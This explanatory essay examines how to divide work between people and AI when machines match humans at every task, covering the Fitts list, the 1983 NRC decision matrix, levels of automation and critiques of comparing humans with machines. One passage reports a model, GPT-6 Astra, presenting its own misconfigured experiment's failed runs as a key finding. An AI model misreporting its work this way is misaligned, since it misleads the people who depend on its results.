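# Allocating functions between humans and AI when the machine matches humans on every task

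## Function allocation and what it means for a machine to match people

Function allocation is the part of system design in which designers decide which work goes to people, which to machines and which to both. It belongs to human factors engineering, the study of how to fit equipment and work to people, and its stakes are highest in places such as cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. A literature review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), starts any allocation with two questions: whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance because safety requires it, and whether it is achievable. Designers can seldom answer yes to both, so most systems combine human and machine work.

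A function is a piece of work that a system must accomplish, described without saying who or what does it. Take the triage desk of a hospital emergency department, which sorts arriving patients by urgency. Its functions include:

- registering each arrival;
- measuring pulse, blood pressure and temperature;
- finding out what is wrong;
- assigning an urgency level, from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait);
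- watching the waiting room for people who are getting worse;
- calling a doctor when someone cannot wait.

"The nurse takes the pulse" already assigns the task to a person, while "measure the pulse" could be done by a nurse or a wrist sensor. Sometimes the work needs neither a person nor an active machine. According to the same review, gravity and the natural circulation of coolant keep some reactor designs safe in an emergency.

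### Doing the work and having authority over it

Authority over a task is the right and the power to set its goals, overrule decisions and stop it, as distinct from carrying it out. At a triage desk, software might assign every urgency level while a senior nurse can change any of them and the hospital's medical director decides that chest pain outranks a broken wrist. Alternatively, nurses could do all the measuring and questioning while the software's ranking is final, so that people do most of the work but have little authority over it.

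*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) builds this separation into a classification of work with generative AI. Decision-making authority is one of its eight task dimensions. In each pair of one person and one AI system, one partner holds the decision rights and the other contributes, and the classification grades the possible arrangements in 20 steps. A split of this kind already exists in programming. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its Claude coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

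Authority is hard to separate fully from skill, because using authority well takes skill. Deciding when to overrule an urgency level is itself a task, and a machine might learn to do it as well as a senior nurse does. But a hospital or a legislature still has to grant the machine the right to decide, and people who agree on how skilled the machine is can still disagree about whether to grant it.

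### Thresholds, task by task and for the whole system

An automation threshold is the level of machine performance or cost at which an organization hands a task to the machine. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried to find out how close its own staff's work was to that point. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI output against the criteria that human employees have to meet, with 100% as the score at which handing over a task would be fine. The best models averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

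On one task, making basic charts, Claude Fable 5.1 did produce acceptable work in one try most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. Epoch accepted less than perfect reliability and automated the task only partly, which suggests that the threshold an organization uses in practice can be softer than the one it writes down.

Epoch's approach considers one task at a time. At the triage desk, the machine would probably take over registration early, then the measurements, then perhaps the choice of urgency level. Each step could be sound on its own even if no one had decided what job the nurse should be left with, or noticed that the nurse who used to take the blood pressure also saw when a patient's skin had turned gray. Deciding about the whole system means comparing complete desks (all human, mixed, all machine) by what happens to the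 patients.

The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a machine performs each of the six functions correctly for 95% of patients, and that its errors are independent. It then gets all six right for only about 74% of patients (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735). The same calculation gives 74% for nurses who are equally accurate on each function. But if nurses catch one another's mistakes and the machine does not catch its own, the desk staffed by nurses is safer, even though nurses and machine score the same on every function.

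### What "as well as people" can mean

Parity means that the machine performs every task as well as people do, and superiority means that it performs every task better. Both depend on how one measures performance, and the most common measure, the average, can hide the most important differences in performance.

Imagine that a nurse and a machine each sort the same 1,000 patients on the five-level scale:

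| | Errors of one level | Errors of four levels | Total levels off | Average error per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Machine | 42 | 2 | 50 | 0.05 |

The averages are identical, and the machine makes fewer mistakes, 44 against 50. But its two large errors sent patients who needed a doctor immediately to the very back of the queue. If harm grows with the square of the error, the nurse's mistakes add up to 50 units of harm and the machine's to 74. A small trial could easily miss this difference. With two such errors per 1,000 patients, a trial of 100 patients has about an 82% chance of containing none, and a trial needs roughly 1,500 patients for a 95% chance of containing at least one. A tired nurse could just as well be the one who makes the rare disastrous error, so equal average error does not show that the nurse and the machine are equally safe.

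Matching people on tests also doesn't guarantee matching them in use. Hong and colleagues point out that test makers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people and favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the test. Their own trial revealed a failure that a simpler test might have missed. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A triage test built from written case descriptions can also miss failures, because the description already includes the fainting spell that a real patient may forget to mention.

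A machine can match people on quality and still be too expensive to use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks. A machine that falls short of people can also be worth using. For example, a hospital might reasonably accept one that is slightly worse than a nurse if no nurse would otherwise be available at night.

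The difference between parity and superiority matters because the comparison rule assigns each function to whichever performs it better, person or machine. The best-known form of the rule is the Fitts list, an early catalog of what each does better. The rule assigns every function to a machine that is superior at all of them, but if the machine only matches people, the choice has to rest on something else, such as cost. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, this old heuristic may no longer have a role in allocation as machines come to rival or exceed people at work once thought uniquely human.

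A machine that matches people at a function can also overtake them quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If these are win rates, as the design suggests, Claude went from level with the researchers to clearly ahead of them in five months, at least at the difficult moments selected for the experiment.

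### How near the premise is at the end of 2026

The best models are close to expert level on many professional tasks done at a computer, but their performance varies from task to task. Mollick (2026) asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and answered "almost." The model rebuilt a notoriously hard 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website, which Mollick thought would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless. Fable fixed such problems within minutes of being told about them, but it had not found them itself. Mollick's standard also leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

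Models look weaker when they are tested against a workplace standard. Epoch's October trial tested six models on 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and none met the employee standard. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met it in a later round either, although that round included these two stronger models. The best model scored 12% on GDPx, a benchmark of hard tasks in 11 fields including law, finance and chip design, when Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced it at the start of November (2026, *GDPx*). GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month. Because GDPx is designed to separate the strongest models from one another, a low score is weak evidence about how those models compare with an ordinary lawyer or engineer.

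The usual measure for long software tasks is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time a person needs for the software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, against about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few very long tasks that the model could not do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring such abilities was becoming harder. A long horizon does not mean that a system matches people, because the system still fails about half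 the tasks of that length, and a programmer would be expected to do better.

The most direct figures on a whole line of work come from AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Here "led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic's own product therefore estimated its own contribution, though the rise is too steep to be explained by rating error alone. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously,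 according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The outside evaluator METR (2026) reached a compatible view, judging it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR also studied Anthropic from inside from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping researchers rather than replacing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

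Physical work is furthest from parity. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice runs and was then tested on ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. No model could reliably put a dish in a dishwasher, and none got a single item of laundry to stay in the washing machine.

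Controlling real robots is harder still. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that the top language model finishes one in ten of the most difficult tasks on one real-robot benchmark, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. But performance is improving quickly. Across five benchmarks, the best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) describes a similar jump in tests where a two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

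Parity on every task is therefore hypothetical. Machines already match people, or nearly do, on some tasks, such as making a routine chart, but plainly do not on others, such as doing the laundry. Parity is still worth considering because organizations hand over work one task at a time, and the list of tasks that qualify is growing quickly. It would also change the allocation problem by settling one of the two questions designers start from, whether complete automation is achievable, while leaving open whether it is mandatory, or even desirable.

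### The question and the main answers

If a machine can perform every function as well as people can, which functions, and how much authority, should people keep?

One answer is to assign each task by comparing performance and accept that little or nothing may remain for people. Another is to reject the comparison on the ground that people and machines work as one unit whose parts cannot be scored separately. Economists argue that people may keep work even when a machine does it better, because the machine's time has other uses. The remaining answers give reasons that do not depend on who performs better: people should set the purposes, someone must be answerable for decisions, human control protects against machines that people have misjudged, or the work is good for those who do it. Much also depends on two factual questions: whether a person adds anything to a machine that is already as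 good or better, and whether people can control work they no longer do.

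## The case for giving each function to the better performer

The comparison rule began as advice for American air traffic control. Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951) wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, to advise the Air Navigation Development Board on the design of a future national system. The planners could let equipment run the traffic alone, have people monitor the equipment, leave people a few critical functions, or keep controllers in charge and give them better displays. To help the planners choose, the researchers looked for a general way of dividing work between people and machines.

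They started from what psychologists then knew about the limits of human performance, such as overload, fatigue, boredom and a small short-term memory. They described operators and equipment in the same terms, as devices that take in signals, process them and act. This let them list 11 respects in which one surpassed the other:

| People surpass machines at | Machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
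| detecting very faint light or sound | responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | reasoning deductively, including calculation |
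| reasoning inductively | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at." Read literally, the list yields the comparison rule, but the original report was more cautious. It acknowledged that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and it mentioned cost, training and maintenance as further considerations. It also expressed doubt that people could monitor complex automatic equipment and take over when it failed.

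An engineer can accept the rule of giving each function to the better performer without accepting every entry on the list. Computers now beat people at several things in the left column, which lists human strengths, so following the rule means moving those entries to the machine column on the right. Both columns would be empty if machines matched people on every task, and every entry would be on the right if machines were better at all of them.

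### The list as a theory of automation

Critics have called the list outdated and static, and have said it leaves out the organization around the work. But when Older and colleagues collected practitioners' views in 1997, the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

Defenders of the list explain its survival by treating it as a scientific theory instead of a design manual. They say it is meant to explain and predict which functions organizations automate, so it has to pass the same tests as any other theory. Its assumptions are plausible, they argue, because performance is the main reason for automating anything, and machines take over where they beat people on precision, power, speed or cost. The list also fits what psychologists know about human limits, and even Jordan, one of its sharpest critics, granted in 1963 that its facts were correct.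 Anyone can understand it, and no competing theory is as simple. It describes real systems well, since in cockpits and control rooms machines usually collect data and make routine adjustments while operators diagnose, plan and decide. It also covers both physical and mental work and, more arguably, the machines of different decades.

The list omits much, including job satisfaction, differences between individuals and how one function depends on another. Its defenders reply that more detailed models apply to fewer situations. One such model estimates a car driver's workload from the driver's age, the speed and the curvature of the road, and uses the estimate to set the delay between messages to the driver. The estimate is precise, but it would not help someone design a reactor. The defenders also object that theories based on teamwork between people and machines, rather than on comparing them,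 do not settle whether a designer should automate a function, and that it is hard to see what evidence would refute these theories.

This defense works best for the decades when machines were good at routine work and poor at judgment, because the list's predictions mostly matched the facts. That record is little help when machines match people on every task, and by the 1980s critics had pointed out that the list ignores functions that both perform equally well. A theory of what organizations automate also doesn't show what they should automate. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list," and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading."

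### When a worse performer costs lives

The comparison rule becomes a moral claim when poor performance injures people. Suppose an emergency department sees 60,000 patients a year. Its nurses seriously harm 3 in every 1,000 by sending them to the wrong queue, and a machine would harm 2. Keeping the nurses in this role then harms 60 more patients a year. Whoever decides to keep them owes those patients a justification, and habit or professional pride is a weak one.

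Under this argument, whoever keeps the worse performer has to justify that choice, and a good justification may or may not exist. The same applies to a hospital that buys a machine worse than its nurses.

Some human weaknesses are well established. Cummings (2014) notes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that people find it very hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes and that their muscles respond about half a second late. The paper also cites evidence that cars with radar can brake more effectively by themselves than a driver can. Counts of human error are weaker evidence. In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) attributed to human error about half of the accidents that led to a release of radiation. But this count omits the accidents that operators prevented, and it does not show what an automatic system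 would have done in their place. Pulliam and colleagues used the figure to argue for more design work on the human role, which then received less than 10% of the effort.

The strength of the moral argument depends on how much better one performer is than the other. If humans and the machine perform exactly equally well, the choice between them harms nobody and the argument favors neither. Once the machine is better at every task, the argument applies to every function at once.

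### The paradox of comparability

Several writers noticed early on that the comparison seems to favor the machine from the start. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the function in terms that fit both.
2. A description exact enough for a fair comparison also tells an engineer what a machine would have to do.
3. Sooner or later an engineer can build that machine, and can probably make it faster or more consistent than the person.
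4. Comparison therefore hands machines every function that designers can describe exactly, and leaves people with the ones that nobody has managed to describe.

Jordan concluded in 1963 that a machine can replace any person who is comparable to it. Reason framed this as a dilemma in 1987. A machine should perform any task that someone can describe exactly, and all other tasks need the "ill-defined flexibility of a human being." Fitts had reached much the same view in 1962. He wrote that if engineers cannot build a machine that matches a person at some function, this "simply indicates our ignorance" of human psychology.

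The weak point in Jordan's paradox used to be the step from scoring a function to building a machine for it. A hospital can check a nurse's urgency levels against what later happened to the patients without knowing how the nurse chose them. In 1963, engineers could not automate a great deal of skilled work that could be scored this way, because nobody could write down the method. Machine learning has narrowed that gap, since a system can learn from scored examples without a written method. A reliable way of scoring the results may now be all an engineer needs, so the paradox is harder to escape than when Jordan described it.

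Defenders of the list reply that it never reduced people to machines, because it includes induction, judgment and improvisation among human strengths, and nobody could describe those abilities mechanically. The report noted in 1951 that no one had built a machine that could reason inductively. On this reading, the list keeps a place for people because they can do some things that no machine can.

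That reply fails under parity because the machine, by definition, does as well as people at the functions that call for judgment. Even if it has no real judgment and reaches equally good results in some other way, the difference cannot affect the allocation, because the comparison rule is based only on how well a performer carries out the function. Anyone who wants to reserve these functions for people needs a reason that doesn't depend on performance.

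### The 1983 decision matrix

Pulliam and colleagues developed a more careful comparison of humans and machines in nuclear control rooms for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They objected to the assumption that machines do well whatever people do badly. For example, both are very good at slowly sorting objects by size, and in 1983 neither was well suited to weighing many competing values. Human and machine performance therefore have to be estimated separately for each function.

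On their chart, human performance runs along the horizontal axis and machine performance up the vertical axis, each from unsatisfactory to excellent. Where a function falls on the chart determines what to do with it:

- If only the person's performance is unacceptable, automate the function.
- If only the machine's performance is unacceptable, give the function to a person.
- If both are unacceptable, redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort.
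- If both are acceptable but one is substantially better, normally choose the better one.
- If both are acceptable and close to each other, decide on other grounds.

The functions in the last group lie in a band around the diagonal line where person and machine perform equally well. A function stays in the band if the machine is only slightly better, but falls in the region for automation if the machine is much better. Pulliam and colleagues set no numerical boundaries because they thought human and machine performance were both too complex to put on a scale.

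The matrix is part of a longer procedure. A small team of engineers and human factors specialists takes the functions one at a time and spends only a few minutes on each, because a later stage will test its decisions. In simplified form, the team works through these steps:

1. It automates functions that a machine must perform because the conditions would injure a person, the task is beyond human ability, or law or safety policy requires it.
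2. It gives people the functions that they must perform because of the law, a labor agreement, or the principle that people keep ultimate control of the plant.
3. It breaks each remaining function into parts such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and responding, and estimates how well a person and a machine would do.
4. It gives the function to whichever has a clear advantage, or splits it if different parts suit different performers.
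5. It gives the crew some functions that either could perform well, provided that the work is not demeaning and helps to keep the crew informed or satisfied.
6. It allocates whatever is left by "other criteria."

Those other criteria are relative cost, consistency with earlier designs, the technologies available, and the preferences of the crew, the management and the designers. In 1983 they were a way to allocate leftover functions. At parity they would decide nearly everything that the first two steps had not already settled. The method does not rank them, so it provides no way to decide, for instance, when the crew wants to keep a function that management would find cheaper to automate.

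The main justification for the fifth step, which seems to protect a place for people, is that the crew "is present and paid for." This assumes that there is a crew, which was a safe assumption in 1983 because many other functions required one. If machines match people at every function, the decision also includes whether to employ a crew at all.

### Five functions at parity and at superiority

A lot depends on the exact wording of the rule, as an example with five functions from the triage desk shows. Nurses now perform all five. The invented scores below give the percentage of cases handled correctly, and every score is acceptable.

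| Function | Nurse | Machine at parity | Machine at superiority | Machine's lead at superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring vital signs | 97 | 97 | 99 | 2.1% |
| Finding out what is wrong | 85 | 85 | 88 | 3.5% |
| Assigning an urgency level | 88 | 88 | 90 | 2.3% |
| Watching the waiting room | 80 | 80 | 95 | 18.8% |
| Calling a doctor in time | 94 | 94 | 95 | 1.1% |

Suppose the hospital hands a function to the machine only if the machine performs it better than the nurse. At parity, the nurses keep all five functions. They would lose all five if the hospital also handed over functions that the machine performs equally well, because at parity that includes every function.

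The strict rule protects the existing arrangement rather than people. If the machine had already taken over the measurements, an equally strict rule for handing work back would leave them with the machine. The strict rule gives no answer for a new hospital, which has no existing arrangement. All five functions lie exactly on the diagonal of the 1983 matrix, so performance doesn't determine who should get any of them.

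When the machine outperforms humans on all five functions, both simple rules assign all five to it. The matrix assigns it fewer on performance alone, and the number depends on the width of the band, the range of leads the hospital treats as small. If the band extends to 10%, only watching the waiting room goes to the machine, and the other criteria decide the remaining four functions. If it extends only to 2%, four functions go to the machine, and only calling a doctor is left to the other criteria.

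Choosing the width of the band therefore means deciding how much performance to give up for other reasons. The machine is only two percentage points better at assigning urgency levels, but with 60,000 patients a year, giving that function to humans would mean 1,200 more mistakes. Many of those would be harmless, but even well inside the band, a performance gap can be large enough for the moral argument to apply.

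### Levels of automation

So far each function has gone either to a person or to a machine. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale with intermediate steps, which Cummings reproduces in its later ten-level form. Applied to software that assigns urgency levels, the steps look like this:

1. The software gives no help, and the nurse does everything.
2. It shows the nurse all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
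4. It suggests one.
5. It assigns the suggested level if the nurse approves.
6. It gives the nurse a limited time to veto the level, then assigns it.
7. It assigns the level and always informs the nurse afterward.
8. It informs the nurse only on request.
9. It informs the nurse only if the software itself determines that it should.
10. It decides everything and ignores the nurse.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended the idea in 2000. They divided a task into acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting, and allowed each stage a different level of automation. For example, a triage desk could automate the measurements almost completely but let the software only suggest an urgency level.

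The scale mainly describes who has authority over a decision. The software may do the same analysis at levels 4 through 6, and the levels then differ only in what the nurse must do to accept or stop the result. The scale is therefore useful for describing the options at parity, but it has no rule for choosing among them. A designer who applied the comparison rule to each stage would still automate all four once the machine was better at each.

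Researchers also disagree about how much evidence supports the scales. Kaber has questioned their assumptions about human behavior and called for better models of how operators perform. Jamieson and Skraaning have gone further and suggested dropping levels from design models. Researchers usually predict that more automation will improve routine performance but make failures harder to handle. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this trade-off in simulator research with nuclear operators. If they are right, a designer can learn little from a level number about how well people will perform in a real control room. Cummings defends the scales more modestly, arguing that nobody meant them as rigid criteria and that they gave engineers a language for discussing design.

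### Allocation by uncertainty

Cummings instead proposes using the amount of uncertainty in a task to guide allocation. The proposal builds on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behavior. Skill-based behavior is practiced and automatic, like holding an aircraft level. Rule-based behavior follows a procedure, like working through a checklist after an engine warning. Knowledge-based behavior uses a mental model to deal with an unfamiliar situation, like the captain's decision to land a US Airways plane on the Hudson River in 2009. Cummings adds expertise, which people acquire by using their knowledge under very different conditions.

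The case for automation weakens as uncertainty rises from skills to rules, knowledge and expertise. Skills are the best candidates for automation, provided that sensors reliably detect errors. Rules are possible candidates if they are well established, although a route planner can follow its rules perfectly and still send a driver toward an accident it has no information about. For knowledge and expertise, Cummings recommends that people do the reasoning with help from computers.

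This is a better guide than a fixed list because it considers the situation as well as the performer. An autopilot performs worse with iced-over sensors than with good data, for example. But the last recommendation depends on what machines could do in 2014. Cummings wrote that expertise was beyond computers "for now," and cited a recent breakthrough in which a program recognized cats in unlabeled images with 15.8% accuracy. A machine that matches humans on every task copes with uncertainty as well as an expert does, so people no longer have an advantage in the upper half of the scale. Cummings's question about whether the sensors are good enough would still matter, and a hospital could ask the same question about the information a nurse receives.

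### A recent test with a robot arm

In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested whether the old division of labor holds when a person and a robot handle the same tool. Their 26 participants "polished" damage off a screen with a tool mounted on a robot arm. The job required moving the tool to the right place and pressing with the right force, and each participant tried all four ways of assigning these two parts to the person or the robot. Pressing on a spot with no remaining damage created new damage, which the researchers counted as error.

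| Who positions / who presses | Median time (seconds) | Median new damage (points) | Median sense of own autonomy (1–21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person / person | 110 | 0 | 20.5 |
| Person / robot | 113 | 21 | 18.5 |
| Robot / person | 109 | 12,368 | 6.5 |
| Robot / robot, person supervising | 91 | 5,269 | 4.5 |

According to the list, the person should guide the tool and the robot should supply the steady force. Participants who worked this way caused less new damage, felt less frustrated and rated the system as more useful and satisfying than when the roles were reversed, although they were no faster. This result supports using the list to split a task between a person and a robot.

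The experiment gives less support to splitting the task at all. Neither split beat manual work on time or damage. Having the robot do both parts under supervision was by far the fastest arrangement, and the new damage it caused did not differ significantly from that of manual work. The robot's speed and errors were partly design choices, because the researchers had tuned it to work near the limit of human speed and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, which participants could stop by pressing a button.

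A manager who cared only about speed would choose the supervised robot. The participants ranked it second, behind guiding the tool themselves while the robot supplied the force. Most were young men who used the system for a single session, so their preferences might change over months of work. Still, the experiment shows that people's preferences can favor keeping a person on a task when the performance figures do not.

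### Why the research literature leaves decisions to people

Most researchers who write about allocation do not recommend full automation. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, published on December 31, 2025, covers 123 sources that the regulator's staff selected from 8,729 search results. Of those sources, 111 discussed how to keep people involved in the work of automated systems, and nearly all of the 111 held that people should keep authority over decisions. The literature overwhelmingly favored moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale.

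According to the review, much of this agreement stems from the limits of machines, which cannot yet develop and exercise judgment and expertise. Some of the sources add that people use context better and so cope better with uncertainty. Both reasons depend on people outperforming machines, so neither would justify reserving decisions for people once machines performed as well.

Other reasons in the literature are less directly about who performs better. Operators who hand over too much can lose their skills and their understanding of what the system is doing. But this matters mainly if they may have to take over again, and they will need to do so more often if the machine often fails or encounters situations it cannot handle.

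The agreement is also weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of sources. Most of the qualitative methods in the review are based on the same two works on levels of automation, so they are not independent. Because the review covers research since 1983, much of that research concerns machines far less capable than today's. The review leaves out research on driving, where automation has taken on many decisions, because the staff considered driving too different from running a reactor.

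The staff's own proposal for the future is closer to the comparison rule. They suggest listing everything a plant has to do without assuming who or what should do it. Designers could then allocate each action according to the capabilities, limitations and spare capacity of operators, AI, automatic safety systems and passive features such as natural cooling. This approach would compare more candidates and would not reserve decisions for people if a machine could make them equally well.

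### A model that predicts a lasting human share

*Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. In its mathematical model, people end up with about a third of all tasks even though each task goes to the better performer and machines keep improving. If that result followed from the allocation rule itself, people would need no other argument for keeping a role.

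The model gives each task one score for a person and one for a machine. In every period people hand over the tasks at which the machine has caught up, and they never take them back. Alpay and colleagues prove that this process settles into a stable division of work. A world in which machines do every task is also stable, so the proof does not show that people keep any. The model has the same ambiguity as the triage example. As the text describes it, people hand over a task only when the machine is strictly better. Under the formula they also hand it over when the scores are equal, so parity on every task would leave them with none.

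The lasting third comes from a separate equation for the automated share of tasks, *x*:

*dx/dt = α(1 − x) − βx*

Here *α* is the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks, and *β* is the rate at which new human work appears, in proportion to the work already automated. The automated share, *x*, stops changing when the two flows balance, at *x* = *α*/(*α* + *β*). With *α* = 0.10 and *β* = 0.05, machines end up doing two-thirds of the tasks. Alpay and colleagues state that these values are "not empirically derived."

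The human share of tasks is *β*/(*α* + *β*), so the comparison rule does not affect it. If new human work appears at a rate (*β*) of 0.10, people keep half of all tasks. At 0.01 they keep about 9%, and at zero they eventually keep none.

New tasks have appeared throughout the history of technology, so a positive *β* is a reasonable assumption about the past. But the model depends on new tasks that people perform better than machines. If machines match or surpass people at every task, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, the model's formula assigns the new work to machines as well, and *β* in effect falls to zero.

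Two other simulations in the paper also leave people with work, but only because they stop in 2045. In one, the machine improves steadily and takes over ever more complex tasks, reaching 60% of all tasks by that year. Continuing the same equation gives about 99% by 2081 and every task by about 2109. In the other, people keep complex work because they earn a higher payoff from it than the machine does, but on the paper's figures the machine's payoff catches up in 2060.

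Alpay and colleagues consider whether machines could eventually do everything. They answer that people have always found new advantages and that society may choose to keep some work human, as many would want for courtrooms. They suggest that the model could include such choices by reserving certain tasks for people, whatever the machine can do. That would guarantee people a lasting share of the work, but only by exempting those tasks from the comparison of human and machine performance.

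## The case against dividing work by comparing people and machines

The comparison rule assumes that a designer can score people and machines on the same scale, and that handing over one function leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Critics have disputed both assumptions since the 1960s. They hold that asking whether a person or a machine performs a function better is the wrong way to divide work, regardless of which one does.

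### Complementarity as Jordan meant it

Swain and Wohl reviewed how designers allocated functions in equipment for testing other equipment. They concluded that no adequate method existed, and that ten years of research had brought the field no closer to one than Fitts had in 1951. In 1963, soon after their review, Jordan blamed this failure on the habit of comparing people with machines, which leads to replacing people wherever they are comparable to machines. Jordan argued that people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but completely inflexible, so designers should ask how to combine them so that each supplies what the other lacks.

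Jordan called this relationship complementarity, using the word to describe what people and machines are like, regardless of how well they have been measured to perform together. Later researchers usually use it for a measured result, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

Jordan's claim that only people are flexible and inconsistent fits the machines of 1963 better than today's. A language model can improvise and may answer the same question differently a second time, so it has some of both traits. Once the machine matches people on every task, including those that call for flexibility, this contrast no longer gives people a role.

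### The substitution myth

A later objection, which does not depend on machines being rigid, concerns the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take a person's place in a task while everything else about the work stays the same. Sarter, Woods and Billings introduced the term in 1997. Dekker and Woods used the idea to reject the Fitts list altogether in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

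Suppose a triage desk replaces the nurse's blood pressure cuff with more accurate wrist sensors. Someone now has to check that each sensor fits and work out whether a strange reading means a sick patient or a loose strap. Nobody compared people and machines on these tasks, because they were not on the original list of functions. The nurses also get better at spotting trends on a screen and worse at judging a patient by touch, so the scores used to justify the sensors are out of date. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strength "creates new human strengths and weaknesses."

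Dekker and Woods therefore recommend that developers stop asking who does what and ask how to make people and machines "get along together."

Engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran a simulation for NASA that shows how automation can change work without removing much of it. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation* describes a simulated airliner approaching Los Angeles under four divisions of labor. In the most automated version, the flight computer received the air traffic controllers' instructions and managed the whole flight path. In the next, the pilot received the instructions and entered them into the computer. In the mixed version, the computer steered the route while the pilot managed the descent. In the mostly manual version, the pilot set each heading, altitude and speed for the autopilot to hold.

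| Division of labor | Average pilot actions per flight | Functions the machine performs but the pilot answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 543 | 3 |
| Mostly automated | 544 | 2 |
| Mixed | 902 | 1 |
| Mostly manual | 773 | 0 |

The pilot was busiest in the mixed version, which combined the manual version's button-pressing with the automated versions' monitoring. The two automated versions required fewer actions than the manual one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nearly all the remaining work was monitoring. Johnson concludes that automation changed the kind of work the pilot did instead of reducing the amount.

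The pilots in this study were also software. The engineers decided in advance what a pilot would have to check, so the counts follow from those assumptions and are weak evidence about real crews. Automation also had clear benefits in the same simulation. The pilot's checklists and other procedures were interrupted about once in five flights in the two automated versions, compared with about once per flight in the other two. Automation also kept the aircraft closer to the commanded speed.

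### People and machines as one system

If automating a task changes the people around it, a designer can learn little by testing the machine alone. Hollnagel and Woods proposed in 1983 that designers treat people and machines as a joint system, a single unit that pursues goals and adjusts its own behavior. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, applied the idea to the computer advisers of the day. A typical adviser selected which information the user had to enter, then produced a diagnosis that the user could accept or override. Its builders judged it by how often the diagnosis was right.

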